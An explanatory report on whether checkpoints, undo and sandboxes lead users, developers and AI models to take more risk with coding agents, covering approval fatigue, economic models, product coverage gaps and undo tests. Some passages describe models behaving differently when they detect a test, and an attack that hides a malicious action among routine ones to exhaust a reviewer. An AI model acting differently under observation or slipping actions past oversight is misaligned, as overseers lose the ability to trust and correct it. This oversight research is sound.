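# Risk compensation from checkpoints, undo and sandboxes for AI agents

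## What checkpoints, undo and sandboxes do, and what risk compensation means

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as editing files, running commands, querying databases and sending messages. Some of their mistakes are destructive, so the companies that build agents have added safeguards. A checkpoint is a saved state of files or a conversation that the user can restore, and restoring it is called rollback. A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. A staging environment is a copy or holding area where changes wait for review before they reach the real system.

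Risk compensation is riskier behaviour in response to a safety measure. Economists and psychologists have debated it for half a century, mostly about cars. The same debate now applies to AI agents. Someone who knows she can undo an agent's work may let it do more and run for longer, and may check less of what it does. That may be sensible, but it may also expose her to mistakes she can't undo, such as an email to the wrong customer.

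### One task from start to finish

In a coding agent, a large language model produces text that can include tool calls, which are structured requests to use a tool. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out each request and returns the result, and the model then makes its next request. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of how agents damage their users' files, note that this loop can run hundreds of times in a session, on the user's machine and with the user's privileges.

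Suppose a programmer at a small online shop asks an agent to add a delivery-notes field to the order form and to email the warehouse once it works. If the agent is Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, each instruction from the user creates a new checkpoint as a safeguard before the agent changes anything, according to Anthropic's documentation.

The agent then edits the files behind the order form. The harness supplies the editing tool, so it can identify the file the agent is about to change and first show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse that one action. By default, Claude Code asks before it modifies files or runs most commands, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains; other products, including Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, let the agent write inside the project folder without asking. Any of them may also offer a form of auto-approve, a setting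 that lets the agent act without approval prompts. If the edit breaks the form, the programmer opens a menu, picks an earlier point in the session and restores the code, the conversation or both.

The agent next runs shell commands, which are lines of text that tell the operating system to run a program. It installs a software package, runs the tests and starts a script that adds a column to the shop's database. The harness has much less information to work with here, because it receives the command but not a description of what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues describe a routine build command that pulls in a malicious package, which then reads the user's login key. The approval prompt shows an ordinary build command, so a reasonable person approves it.

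A sandbox acts at this step because the operating system enforces its limits while the command runs, whatever the command looks like. According to Anthropic's documentation, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, and they need approval to connect to a new network address. The checkpoint is little help here because Claude Code does not track files that shell commands change.

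The database script needs a staging environment. The agent runs the script on a copy of the database, and the programmer checks the result before she applies the script to the production database, the live one that holds customers' orders. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that does the same for ordinary files by holding an agent's changes in a staging layer until the user commits them.

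Last, the agent emails the warehouse through an outside mail service. An approval prompt can stop the message. A sandbox can stop it only if the request passes through the sandbox, and in Claude Code, requests made through the connectors that link an agent to outside services do not. An outbox that holds messages until a person releases them would be a staging environment for email. No safeguard on the programmer's machine can recall the message once it is sent.

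### Preventing an effect and reversing it

Approval prompts and sandboxes prevent effects, while checkpoints let the user restore the earlier state after damage has happened. Staging also prevents effects, but the agent carries out the action on a copy, so the user can judge the result instead of guessing it from a proposal. Some effects can't be exactly reversed or rehearsed. For those, there may be a compensating action that makes up for the original one, such as a refund for a payment.

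Someone has to notice the damage before it can be reversed. Users usually notice at once when an agent destroys their files, but Zhong and colleagues also found cases in which the user discovered the harm only later, since deleted code may not be apparent at first. In a smaller group of cases the user never found out, typically because credentials had leaked silently. Noticing would not have helped much with the leaks, because a user can replace a leaked password but can't take back information that a thief has already accessed with it.

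Prevention has a different weakness, because somebody must set the sandbox's boundary in advance. Users switch off a sandbox that is too tight for the agent to run the project's tests, but a loose one still lets the agent delete everything inside it. The two kinds of protection therefore complement each other, since the sandbox protects the rest of the machine and the checkpoint can restore some of the files that the sandbox lets the agent change.

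A safeguard's protected scope is the set of effects it can prevent or reverse. An out-of-scope harm is one outside that set, so the same harm can be in scope for one safeguard and out of scope for another. An approval prompt can prevent the warehouse email from being sent, but a checkpoint can neither prevent nor reverse it. A programmer who replaces approval prompts with checkpoints therefore loses protection against bad emails, even if she gains a good deal of protection against bad code.

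### Risk compensation and what people confuse it with

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the United States' car safety rules of the 1960s, including those on seat belts, had made drivers more reckless and had not reduced deaths overall. He argued that fewer people died inside cars but more died on foot or on motorcycles, as Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some of this change in driving but much larger safety gains from the engineering. In Chicago Booth Review's interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his original study "primitive" and says the remaining dispute is about the size of the effect.

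A seat belt does not protect pedestrians, much as a checkpoint does not protect a production database.

James Hedlund said in a lecture to a world conference on injury prevention that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. The offset is the share of a measure's expected benefit that this riskier behaviour cancels. Suppose a programmer gives an agent 100 tasks a month, 8 of them damage files, and each repair takes an hour, so she loses 8 hours. Checkpoints cut each repair to 15 minutes. If she changed nothing else, she would lose 2 hours and save 6. But if she feels safer and hands over 200 tasks, she loses 4 hours and saves 4 instead of 6, an offset of one third. At 400 tasks she loses 8 hours again and the offset is 100%, and above 400 she loses more time than she did before she had checkpoints.

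Now suppose that one task in a thousand also leaks a password. Checkpoints do not reduce this risk, so when she runs twice as many tasks, the expected number of leaks doubles, even if she watches each task as closely as before.

The theory behind the Peltzman effect does not require riskier behavior to cancel the whole safety gain, though the name often suggests that it does. The economist David Henderson, who wrote the Econlib piece, compares it to the law of demand, under which people buy more of something when its price falls but don't necessarily spend more in total. Henderson also gives an example of the reverse, in which less protection led to more care. When his young daughter asked to unbuckle on a family drive to fetch a book from the back, he slowed from 65 or 70 miles an hour to 55 until she had it. He also points out that driving faster benefits the driver. Similarly, people benefit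 from handing an agent 200 tasks instead of 100. More exposure is a net loss only if the harm it brings exceeds what people gain from it.

Risk homeostasis is a stronger theory and much easier to refute. Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, concluded that the accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the population's target level of risk. *Accident Models* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's safety encyclopaedia, compares the theory to a thermostat. People compare the risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to accept, and adjust their behaviour until the two match. In this theory, a safer road or a safer cigarette disturbs the balance temporarily, and the accident rate falls permanently only if the target changes.

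If homeostasis held for agents, users would loosen their supervision until expected losses returned to the old level, however good the sandbox. Risk compensation doesn't imply a full return to that level, so evidence that people compensate a little doesn't support homeostasis. Under homeostasis, actual risk can still stay above or below the target when people consistently misjudge it. This matters for agents because a user who rolls back bad edits every day gets constant feedback about file damage but almost none about leaked credentials until one leaks.

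Moral hazard means taking less care because someone or something else bears the consequences of a mistake. The textbook case is the insured homeowner who grows careless about fire. A driver who speeds up because of a seat belt still risks her own injury, so that part of her behaviour is risk compensation without moral hazard. The same isn't true of the added risk to pedestrians. With agents, the two are easy to confuse. A programmer who relaxes because a checkpoint makes a bad edit easy to fix is compensating. If she relaxes because the operations team will have to restore the database, that is moral hazard, and better undo for her own files won't fix it.

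Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an earlier page of Claude Code's documentation, describes approval fatigue as users paying less attention to what they approve after repeatedly clicking "approve". It is caused by too many prompts rather than by feeling safe, so it would happen even without checkpoints or a sandbox. Zhong and colleagues report that users often approve everything blindly or switch to "YOLO mode" (from "you only live once"), in which the agent runs unchecked.

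Approval fatigue is the hardest of these to tell apart from risk compensation in practice. A programmer who installs a sandbox and then turns off approval prompts may feel protected or may just be tired of clicking, and the usage log looks the same either way. Her reason matters because she gives up real supervision if she was reading each prompt carefully, but very little if she had already stopped reading them, in which case the sandbox is close to a pure gain.

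### Who might compensate

Most writing on risk compensation has one person in view, the driver. An agent has at least three parties whose behaviour could change.

The user is the most obvious person who might take more risk. She can approve actions in bulk, give the agent longer tasks or stop reading its changes. Developers of agents openly encourage this. When Anthropic announced checkpoints, it invited users to take on "more ambitious and wide-scale tasks", and its *How we contain Claude across products* tells engineers that with a tight perimeter "you can relax oversight".

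An agent's developer can compensate on the user's behalf by shipping looser defaults. In Claude Code, for example, the sandbox is off by default, but the setting that lets sandboxed commands run without approval prompts is on. A user who enables the sandbox through a settings file therefore loses most prompts for shell commands unless she knows to change the second setting. She may not have felt any safer or decided to supervise less. Companies also compensate in how they use agents themselves. Anthropic writes that it now routinely grants Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It credits both better safeguards and better model training, so the change can't be attributed to sandboxing alone.

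The third party that might compensate is the model, which might act less carefully if it treats its surroundings as a test or a simulation than it would on a live system. A sandbox can look a lot like a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real deployment, which allows them to behave differently in each. This ability makes compensation possible, but the finding doesn't show that models are in fact more reckless in sandboxes, and a model might just as well behave better when it detects a test. The original version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, partly avoided the problem because the model ran inside a sealed virtual machine and was unaware of the confinement.

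For all three parties, two questions need separate answers based on evidence. The first is whether protection raises the autonomy granted to an agent, meaning how much it may do, and for how long, without a person approving each step. The second is whether total harm or out-of-scope harm rises as a result.

Evidence that safeguards lead users to give agents more autonomy doesn't show whether harm rises or falls. Users may double an agent's freedom and still lose less than before if the safeguard is good and the supervision they dropped was mostly reflex clicking. Total harm can also fall while harm outside the safeguard's scope rises, as when users can easily roll back a hundred mistakes but not the deletion of a production database. Even a rise in harm wouldn't show that the safeguard caused it, since more people use agents each year and give them harder work. To show that, researchers would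 need to know how many tasks the agents attempted, how often things went wrong, and what the same people would have allowed the agent to do without a safeguard.

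## How protection could change the autonomy people grant: the theory

A safeguard lowers the expected harm of letting an agent act without approval, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the damage it would do. People tend to do more of something when it becomes less risky, so they may grant the agent more autonomy. Whether they end up safer depends on how much more autonomy they grant and on how much of the harm lies outside what the safeguard protects.

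### A model of one user

We can measure the autonomy the programmer at the online shop grants her agent by the number of actions it takes each month without her approval. Before she has any protection, we set both that number and the expected harm per action to 1, so total harm is also 1. All the values below are illustrative and do not come from data.

Let q be the share of expected harm that lies outside the protected scope, and r the share of in-scope harm that the protection removes. Expected harm per action then falls from 1 to

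c = q + (1 − q)(1 − r)

If a tenth of the harm is out of scope (q = 0.1) and checkpoints remove nine tenths of the rest (r = 0.9), then c = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If she changed nothing else, her total harm would fall by 81%.

Economists call the strength of a response to price its elasticity, here e. At e = 0 she ignores the lower cost, and at e = 1 she doubles the number of actions when the cost halves. The programmer who went from 100 tasks to 200 when checkpoints cut her losses per task to a quarter had an elasticity of 0.5. In general, autonomy becomes

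m = c^(−e)

Total harm is the number of actions times the harm per action, m × c, which equals c^(1−e). Out-of-scope harm rises by a factor of m, because the protection doesn't reduce it.

| Elasticity (e) | Autonomy granted | Total harm | Out-of-scope harm | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 30% |
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 12.1 | 2.29 | 1.21 | 260% |

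At e = 0.5 she has less than half the total harm she started with, but 2.3 times as many leaked passwords and misdirected emails. Adding the two kinds of harm assumes that enough saved repair hours can make up for a leak of customers' data. For someone who rejects that assumption, the relevant figures are in the out-of-scope column, where harm rises at any elasticity above zero.

Better undo raises out-of-scope harm further. With perfect undo (r = 1) and e = 0.5, she grants 3.2 times the original autonomy, so out-of-scope harm rises from 0.23 to 0.32 even though total harm falls from 0.44 to 0.32. If the developer instead leaves undo unchanged and halves the out-of-scope share to q = 0.05, total harm falls to 0.38 and out-of-scope harm to 0.13.

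The model probably exaggerates the response in one respect, because it treats harm as the only cost of delegating. The user also pays fees and spends time writing instructions. If those other costs equal the original expected harm of 1, protection lowers the full cost of an action only from 2 to 1.19. At the same elasticity, she then grants 1.3 times as much autonomy, and total harm falls to 0.25.

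### Misjudging what the protection covers

Now suppose she believes that checkpoints cover everything, so she thinks the harm per action has fallen to 0.1 when it has really fallen to 0.19. At e = 0.5, she grants 3.2 times as much autonomy as she would without protection. Total harm is 0.60, and the extra autonomy offsets about half of the protection's benefit. The offset becomes full at an elasticity of about 0.72, compared with 1 for a well-informed user.

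The mistake matters more when more of the harm falls outside the protection. At e = 0.5, if about a quarter of the original harm falls outside it, total harm is the same as before she installed the protection. If more than a quarter does, she would have been safer without it.

A user who understands the coverage perfectly can grant as much autonomy as the mistaken user if other people bear the out-of-scope harm. The loss she bears per action falls tenfold, from 0.9 to 0.09, so she also grants 3.2 times the autonomy. A clear list of what checkpoints miss would bring the mistaken user back to 2.3 times, but it wouldn't change the behavior of a user whose customers bear the loss.

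### Doing more and taking less care

So far she lets the agent do more but checks each action as carefully as before. Economists of accident law distinguish between these two choices. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the example of driving, where the activity level is how many miles someone drives and the care level is how cautiously she drives each mile. For agents, the activity level is how much the agent does, and the care level is how well someone checks each action.

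A safeguard can change both for good reasons. Shavell (2002) gives an example in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* in which an accident costs 100. With no care, its probability is 15%, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, for a total cost of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care has the lowest total cost, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

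Suppose that, in the same example, an undo feature cuts the loss from an accident from 100 to 19. The total cost is now 2.85 with no care, 4.90 with moderate care and 7.52 with high care. A sensible person stops taking care, and her expected loss still falls from 10 to 2.85. But accidents now happen on 15% of tasks instead of 10%, so any damage that undo can't reverse becomes 50% more frequent.

To add this to the model, let v be the harm per action relative to what it would be at the old level of care. Total harm becomes m × v × c, and out-of-scope harm is multiplied by m × v. With v = 1.5 and e = 0.5, total harm is 0.65 times its old level and out-of-scope harm is 3.4 times its old level.

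It could easily be worse, because her time is limited. If she spends the same hours on supervision while the agent does 2.3 times as much, each action gets less than half as much attention as before. If harm per action rises in the same proportion, v is also 2.3. Total harm returns to 1.00 and out-of-scope harm is 5.3 times what it was, even though the same elasticity looked fairly harmless when care stayed constant.

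She could also spend those hours differently. Suppose she stops reading file edits closely, which raises in-scope harm per action by half, and checks emails and database commands more closely, which cuts out-of-scope harm per action by 60%. Total harm is then 0.40. Out-of-scope harm is 0.09, slightly below the 0.10 she began with, even though the agent takes more than twice as many actions.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a version of this choice with 125 coding-agent actions. Software scored each action for risk and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer judged perfectly up to a set number of reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When that number was 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through if the reviewer saw every action, and 42% if it saw only the 64% of actions with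 the highest risk scores.

The simulation also included an attacker who exploited fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind 50 routine ones. This attack succeeded 40% of the time when the software sent 88% of routine actions for review, but failed when it sent 26%. These results follow from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, and no real reviewers took part. They show that dropping some approval prompts can reduce harm if people tire in roughly this way.

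### When more autonomy is a good use of safety

More autonomy has a benefit that a count of accidents leaves out. In Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, someone who engages in an activity z times gets a benefit b(z). Each time, she spends x on care and causes expected harm p(x)h, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the damage. The best level of activity maximises

b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)

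She should therefore continue until the benefit of doing it once more equals the burden of care plus the expected harm. A safeguard that lowers h raises the best level of activity.

We can use the same reasoning to value the programmer's extra autonomy. If harm is its only downside for her, and she chooses well both before and after she gets checkpoints, we can infer from her elasticity of 0.5 how much additional actions are worth to her. Going from 1 to 2.3 units of autonomy is worth 0.56 to her and adds 0.25 in harm, so she would be wrong to give up the extra work just to have fewer accidents.

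If she thinks checkpoints cover everything, she goes on to 3.2 units. The last part of that increase is worth 0.12 but adds 0.16 in harm, a net loss of 0.04. The loss is fairly small here because only a tenth of the original harm was outside what checkpoints cover.

Matters are worse when customers bear the out-of-scope harm, because their expected losses rise from 0.10 to 0.32 while she collects the benefit of the extra work. A negligence rule corrects this only in part, since people who took reasonable care pay nothing. Shavell shows that they therefore have reason to do too much of a risky activity, even when they do it carefully. A company that checks each agent task to a reasonable standard would have the same reason to run too many tasks. Strict liability removes that reason by making the company pay for all the harm it causes.

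### When the offset is full or more than full

The model above takes the elasticity as given. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* derives the response from what the decision-maker wants, with an AI lab as the example. Other people do an amount S of safety work, and the lab then chooses C, which combines how capable its system is with how widely the lab deploys it. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−C/S). A catastrophe is worth 0 to the lab and survival is worth C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe. The lab therefore maximises

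exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

The lab's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if that is negative. If k is 0, the lab raises C exactly in step with S, an elasticity of 1. This fully offsets any safety work, so the chance of survival stays at 37%.

If k is positive, safety work makes survival less likely. With k = 1, the lab deploys nothing at S = 1, and survival is certain. At S = 2 it chooses C = 1 and survival falls to 61%, and at S = 10 it chooses C = 9 and survival falls to 41%. Trammell gives the example of aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly in them, and there would be fewer crashes.

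Trammell points out that the same function could describe anyone who deploys something that could have one very bad outcome. For example, a company might keep agents away from its production database until it has good backups. Agents can't delete the database before then, so adding the backups makes a deletion possible, but it also lets agents do a lot of useful work.

These results depend on C's benefits having no upper limit. Flying an airliner recklessly would save passengers only a few minutes and perhaps a little money, so once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight. Trammell contrasts this with motor racing, where slightly more speed can win the race and safety is one of the main constraints on drivers.

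By this reasoning, users who still withhold a lot of autonomy have more room to compensate than those who already approve everything blindly. One reader of Trammell's notes applies the point to AI labs, arguing that safety work can't lead labs to relax their restraint if they have no "meaningful restraint" to begin with.

Trammell expects compensation to be partial in most cases, because benefits usually have limits and people adjust slowly. A checkpoint protects its user from the first day, but she may need months of successful rollbacks before she stops reading the agent's changes, so a study of her first few weeks would understate the eventual compensation.

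Overconfidence has a different effect here than in the simpler model. If the lab always believes that others have done twice as much safety work as they have, then with k = 0 it chooses C = 2S, and survival falls from 37% to 14% at every level of S. Further safety work still doesn't change survival, so the offset remains full and does not become more than full.

Another reason to expect smaller offsets with ordinary agents is the size of the loss. In Trammell's model, a catastrophe wipes out everything the lab gained, whereas the programmer loses an afternoon to a broken order form and carries on. The model's extreme results therefore apply much better to mistakes that could end a business than to bad edits.

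### Developers and the people who pay for rollback

Protection could give developers as well as users a reason to be less careful. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss systems that would void or undo agents' actions across many services, for example by reversing a mistaken payment. They see a risk of moral hazard. If rollback were readily available, developers would have less reason to build effective oversight, users would have less reason to monitor their agents, and the consequences of failures would shift to whoever operates the rollback.

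A bank that reverses an agent's payments would bear such a cost, whereas a programmer who restores her own checkpoint does the repair herself. Reversals may also burden the other party to a transaction. Chan and colleagues note that online merchants could struggle to predict demand if customers' agents kept cancelling orders.

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, describe a specific way a developer might become less cautious. An agent can estimate how likely an action is to match what the user wants, and ask her whenever the estimate falls below a threshold. Frequent questions annoy people and cause approval fatigue, so if mistakes become easy to reverse, the developer may be tempted to lower the threshold and let the agent ask less and guess more.

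When undo is available, it can make sense for an agent to ask its user for approval somewhat less often. Suppose a question takes a dollar's worth of the user's attention and a mistake costs her $100. The agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1%. If undo cuts the cost of a mistake to $10, it should ask only above 10%. But if the developer applies the new threshold to everything, including bank transfers that nobody can reverse, the agent may take a 9% chance of losing $100, an expected loss of $9, to save the user a dollar's worth of attention.

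Bhatia and Neuman's example of an irreversible step is a deposit that an agent pays to hold a rental apartment. If the application later fails, no automatic recovery can get the renter's deposit back. They worry that making reversible steps very easy to undo will change how people and agents treat irreversible ones.

Both papers argue from incentives and don't measure behaviour. Bhatia and Neuman call their argument a hypothesis and acknowledge that researchers still dispute risk compensation even in road safety. The argument is plausible because the developer gains from a smoother product while the user or a third party bears the harm from many of the agent's mistakes. But the developer also has reasons to limit the agent's autonomy, since users may abandon an agent that keeps making mistakes, even ones they can fix.

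### The case for checking afterwards

Interface designers have long wanted undo to change people's behaviour. Computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design*, a list that dates from 1985, recommends making actions easy to reverse because this "relieves anxiety" and "encourages exploration of unfamiliar options". A beginner who knows she can undo a command will try it and learn what it does. A researcher who counted only her errors might call this risk compensation and overlook that undo is meant to encourage such exploration.

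The designers also thought that the usual alternative, asking users to confirm an action, didn't work. The interface designer Jef Raskin observed that people get so used to confirmation questions that they click "OK" even when they should click "Cancel" (Salon, 2000). Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, could not recall ever seeing anyone stop at a confirmation box and change their mind.

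Raskin's son Aza took up the argument in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, an article in *A List Apart*. He argued that making a warning harder to dismiss doesn't help much, because people then concentrate on dismissing it. The game *Guild Wars* made players type a character's name before deleting it, which got them thinking about the typing instead of the deletion. He wrote that a good undo lets people close their work "with reckless abandon".

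Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made a similar case for language models in *GoEX*. They built software that carries out the actions a model proposes, and argue that people often find it much easier to judge an action's result than the proposal. For example, it is easier to see whether an order form works than to understand its code by reading it. Their design lets the user undo an action where possible and otherwise limits the damage in advance, for instance by letting an agent read email but not send it.

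If the GoEX paper is right, a user who gives up approval prompts may become a better supervisor. In the model, v would fall below 1 for the harms she can see and reverse, even as m rises. But the paper presents a design and a working prototype, and does not compare how many mistakes people catch before and after execution.

Patil and colleagues accept that checking afterwards isn't always better. They write that tasting a cake is probably the best way to judge it, but that for an audit report it may be better to check how someone produced it. They also warn that feedback on an agent's actions can arrive after other work has come to depend on a mistake. Undoing the mistake may then destroy good work too.

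The older case for undo dealt with simpler situations. A person who closes a document by accident usually notices within seconds, and the document is usually hers alone. One reader of Aza Raskin's article described accidentally deleting other people's text in a shared editor, and asked who should be able to undo what once someone else had typed after the deletion. An agent that works in a team's files raises the same problem on a larger scale.

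The mistake is also harder to notice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the information agents generate as dense, long, fast-moving and scattered across components that may change or disappear. Checking the result therefore works well for catching a mistake in an order form but poorly for catching a password leak that leaves no visible sign.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Reliability is a better reason to grant autonomy than undo is, because a more reliable agent also makes fewer irreversible mistakes. If better training cut every kind of harm per action to 0.19 of its old level,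 the programmer could grant the same 2.3 times the autonomy, and her total out-of-scope harm would fall to 0.44 of its old level instead of rising to 2.3 times.

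## What the protections cover and what they miss

The harm from extra autonomy depends heavily on q, the share of an agent's expected harm that lies outside the protected scope. With checkpoints, q may be small for a user whose agent only edits files, and much larger if the agent also sends email and makes payments. Developers' documentation and a few technical tests show where the protected scope ends, but they aren't enough to determine q.

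### Claude Code's checkpoints

A checkpoint in Claude Code covers the files that Claude changes with its own editing tools, not the whole project folder, and Anthropic lists what that leaves out. If the agent at the online shop empties the order form's file with an editing tool, the programmer can rewind to get the contents back, but rewinding won't restore the file if the agent deletes it with a shell command.

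Rewinding also usually doesn't undo edits made by subagents, which are agents that the main one starts to handle parts of a task. This is true even when they use the same editing tools as the main agent. Rewinding does undo the edits of a skill (a packaged set of instructions) that runs as a subagent in the foreground, but such skills run in the background by default. The problem probably grows as users grant more autonomy, because agents then take on longer tasks, which are the ones most worth splitting up.

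Checkpoints normally don't capture edits made by the programmer or by another session running at the same time, unless those edits are to files the current session has also changed. Claude Code also skips linked files, which point to or share contents with a file elsewhere. Some package managers install code as linked files. The user sees a warning with the number of skipped files, but she can find out which ones only if she turned on a debug log before restoring.

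Claude Code keeps file snapshots for only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and deletes them all about 30 days after the session last saved one. After that, an attempt to rewind can fail without restoring any files. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control, such as Git, which records a project's history.

Zhong and colleagues point out that Git misses files outside the project and any files the user has told it to ignore, which are often sensitive or very large. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder can destroy both the files and the history needed to recover them.

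### Rollback in other agents

Zhong and colleagues compared the approval rules, command filters and sandboxes of six coding agents, but not their rollback features, which differ widely and change quickly.

GitHub changed how rollback works in the command-line version of Copilot, its coding agent, within a few months. In June 2026, GitHub warned that rewinding returned the user's entire workspace to an earlier state, erasing her later edits and deleting any newer files. By September, GitHub described a rewind that restores only the files Copilot changed and skips any that the user has edited since. The old warning was still on the same page, so even a careful reader could have misunderstood what rewinding does.

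The newer version also skips files over 10 megabytes, and it can't restore any changes from a turn in which Copilot changes more than 500 files. The protection is therefore missing for the largest edits, where a user would most want it.

Restoring a checkpoint in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, returns the affected files and the conversation to an earlier point. According to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, it doesn't reverse completed terminal commands, network requests, deployments or changes to outside services. For those, users must rely on whatever recovery the outside service offers.

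Google's Gemini CLI takes a broader snapshot. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, it saves the state of all the project's files before an editing tool changes any of them, so restoring a snapshot taken before a shell command ran should also reverse that command's changes to those files. But the feature is off unless the user edits a settings file. Kilo, another coding agent, does not snapshot files that Git ignores, including the .env files where programmers often keep passwords.

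Replit, an online service for building apps, has the widest coverage of the products described here. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says that each checkpoint includes the project's files, installed packages and database contents. By default, a rollback does not change the database. The user can tick a box to include the development database, which programmers use for testing, but the production database needs a separate procedure. This caution is sensible because automatically rolling back a live shop's database would also remove every order placed since the checkpoint.

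According to *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI removed Codex's experimental undo command, which caused more problems than it solved, and the command-line version had no production-ready replacement as of April 2026. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises users to commit their work to Git frequently so they can undo changes in small steps.

In some products, the settings that grant the most autonomy also remove the checkpoints. Tabnine says its command-line agent makes no checkpoints in YOLO mode, because it creates them during the pause for approval and that mode has no pause. A user who turns off approval prompts because she trusts the checkpoints therefore loses the checkpoints too. Cursor shows no restore button for agents that run in the background or in the cloud. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not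 an option*, this is by design, since those agents change files in a remote environment and not in the user's own folder.

The elasticity model in the theory section is based on the assumption that coverage stays the same as autonomy rises. That assumption doesn't hold for these products, and q can jump at the moment the user relaxes.

### What exact restoration requires

An undo button may not restore the earlier state exactly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration. Someone or something must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent undoing the change must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

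The programmer's private edit to the order form can meet all three conditions. A log of who changed what in a customer database might record the old values, but she may still lack permission to restore them. If the agent publishes a customer's address and then deletes the page, she has a complete record and full authority, but someone may already have read the address.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. Their registry covers 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. They classify 333 as having no effect, mostly because these tools only read information. Of the other 203, they classify 31 as restorable and 115 as irreversible.

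These labels are drafts, and the count doesn't reflect how often agents use each tool. Sufi later reviewed a sample with an AI assistant, including all 31 tools labeled restorable in the registry, and agreed with that label for only one. He put 15 of the others in the compensable class and 15 in the two worse classes. The disagreements were partly about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery. An ordinary user with a "restore" button is unlikely to do better at settling these questions if two people who built the classification can't do so from a tool's description.

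### Testing undo on files and databases

Waghmare and Sufi also tested particular kinds of undo on small examples. In the file tests, a script made the agent's edit, sometimes followed by a colleague's, and then tried to undo the agent's edit in one of three ways. It restored the whole saved file, restored it only if nobody had changed the file since, or attempted a three-way merge. The merge compares the saved, agent-edited and current versions and tries to remove only the agent's changes.

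All three methods worked when nobody else had touched the file. When the colleague had edited a different paragraph, restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. The cautious method stopped without changing the file, while the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had edited the same line, the merge stopped as well and left the decision to a person, but restoring the whole file again erased the later work.

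Whole-file restoration succeeded every time by the most obvious measure, because it returned the file to exactly its state before the agent changed it. The user who presses the button sees undo work and has more reason to rely on it next time. Her colleague bears the loss and may not discover it until later. GitHub changed Copilot's rewind from the first method to something close to the second.

Git and databases raise the same problem. A commit is a set of changes saved to a project's history, and Git can normally undo the latest one cleanly. But when a colleague had committed after the agent, the standard undo command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk. When the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way.

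The database tests used SQLite, a common database engine. The tool for changing rows made each change final before it returned, so a later rollback command had no effect. Reversing the change worked only if the test program had saved the old values beforehand. In another test, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table then returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the colleague's row.

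The researchers also tested what happens when an agent closes a browser tab that holds a half-written draft. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three recovered unsaved text from a rich editor, the kind with formatting buttons. The researchers didn't control all three browsers in the same way, so the results aren't a fair comparison between them, but they do show that the same action by an agent can be reversible on one website and permanent on another.

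All these tests used tiny, made-up examples that Waghmare and Sufi chose to probe particular claims. They show that each failure can happen, but not how often it happens in real projects. Waghmare and Sufi also made edits one after another, so they didn't test what happens when a colleague is typing during the rollback, which could well be worse.

### Why restoring the agent doesn't restore the world

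Restoring an agent returns it to an earlier state of its conversation and perhaps of its files. It does not reverse a payment the agent has already made to a bank, and the agent may no longer have any record of making it.

An agent restored to a checkpoint from before a payment may pay again. Banks and other services commonly guard against accidental repeats by ignoring a second request with the same reference number. This works for an ordinary program, which resends the identical request when it retries. But a language model writes the request afresh and may generate a new number, in which case the bank treats it as a new payment.

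In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. They placed the checkpoint just before the payment. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, compared with none of the ten trials without a restore. Because they designed the test to expose the problem, the 100% rate is weak evidence of how often it happens in everyday use. But they also found reports of related problems, including emails sent twice and repeated charges, for all 12 agent frameworks they examined. None of the 12 guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once.

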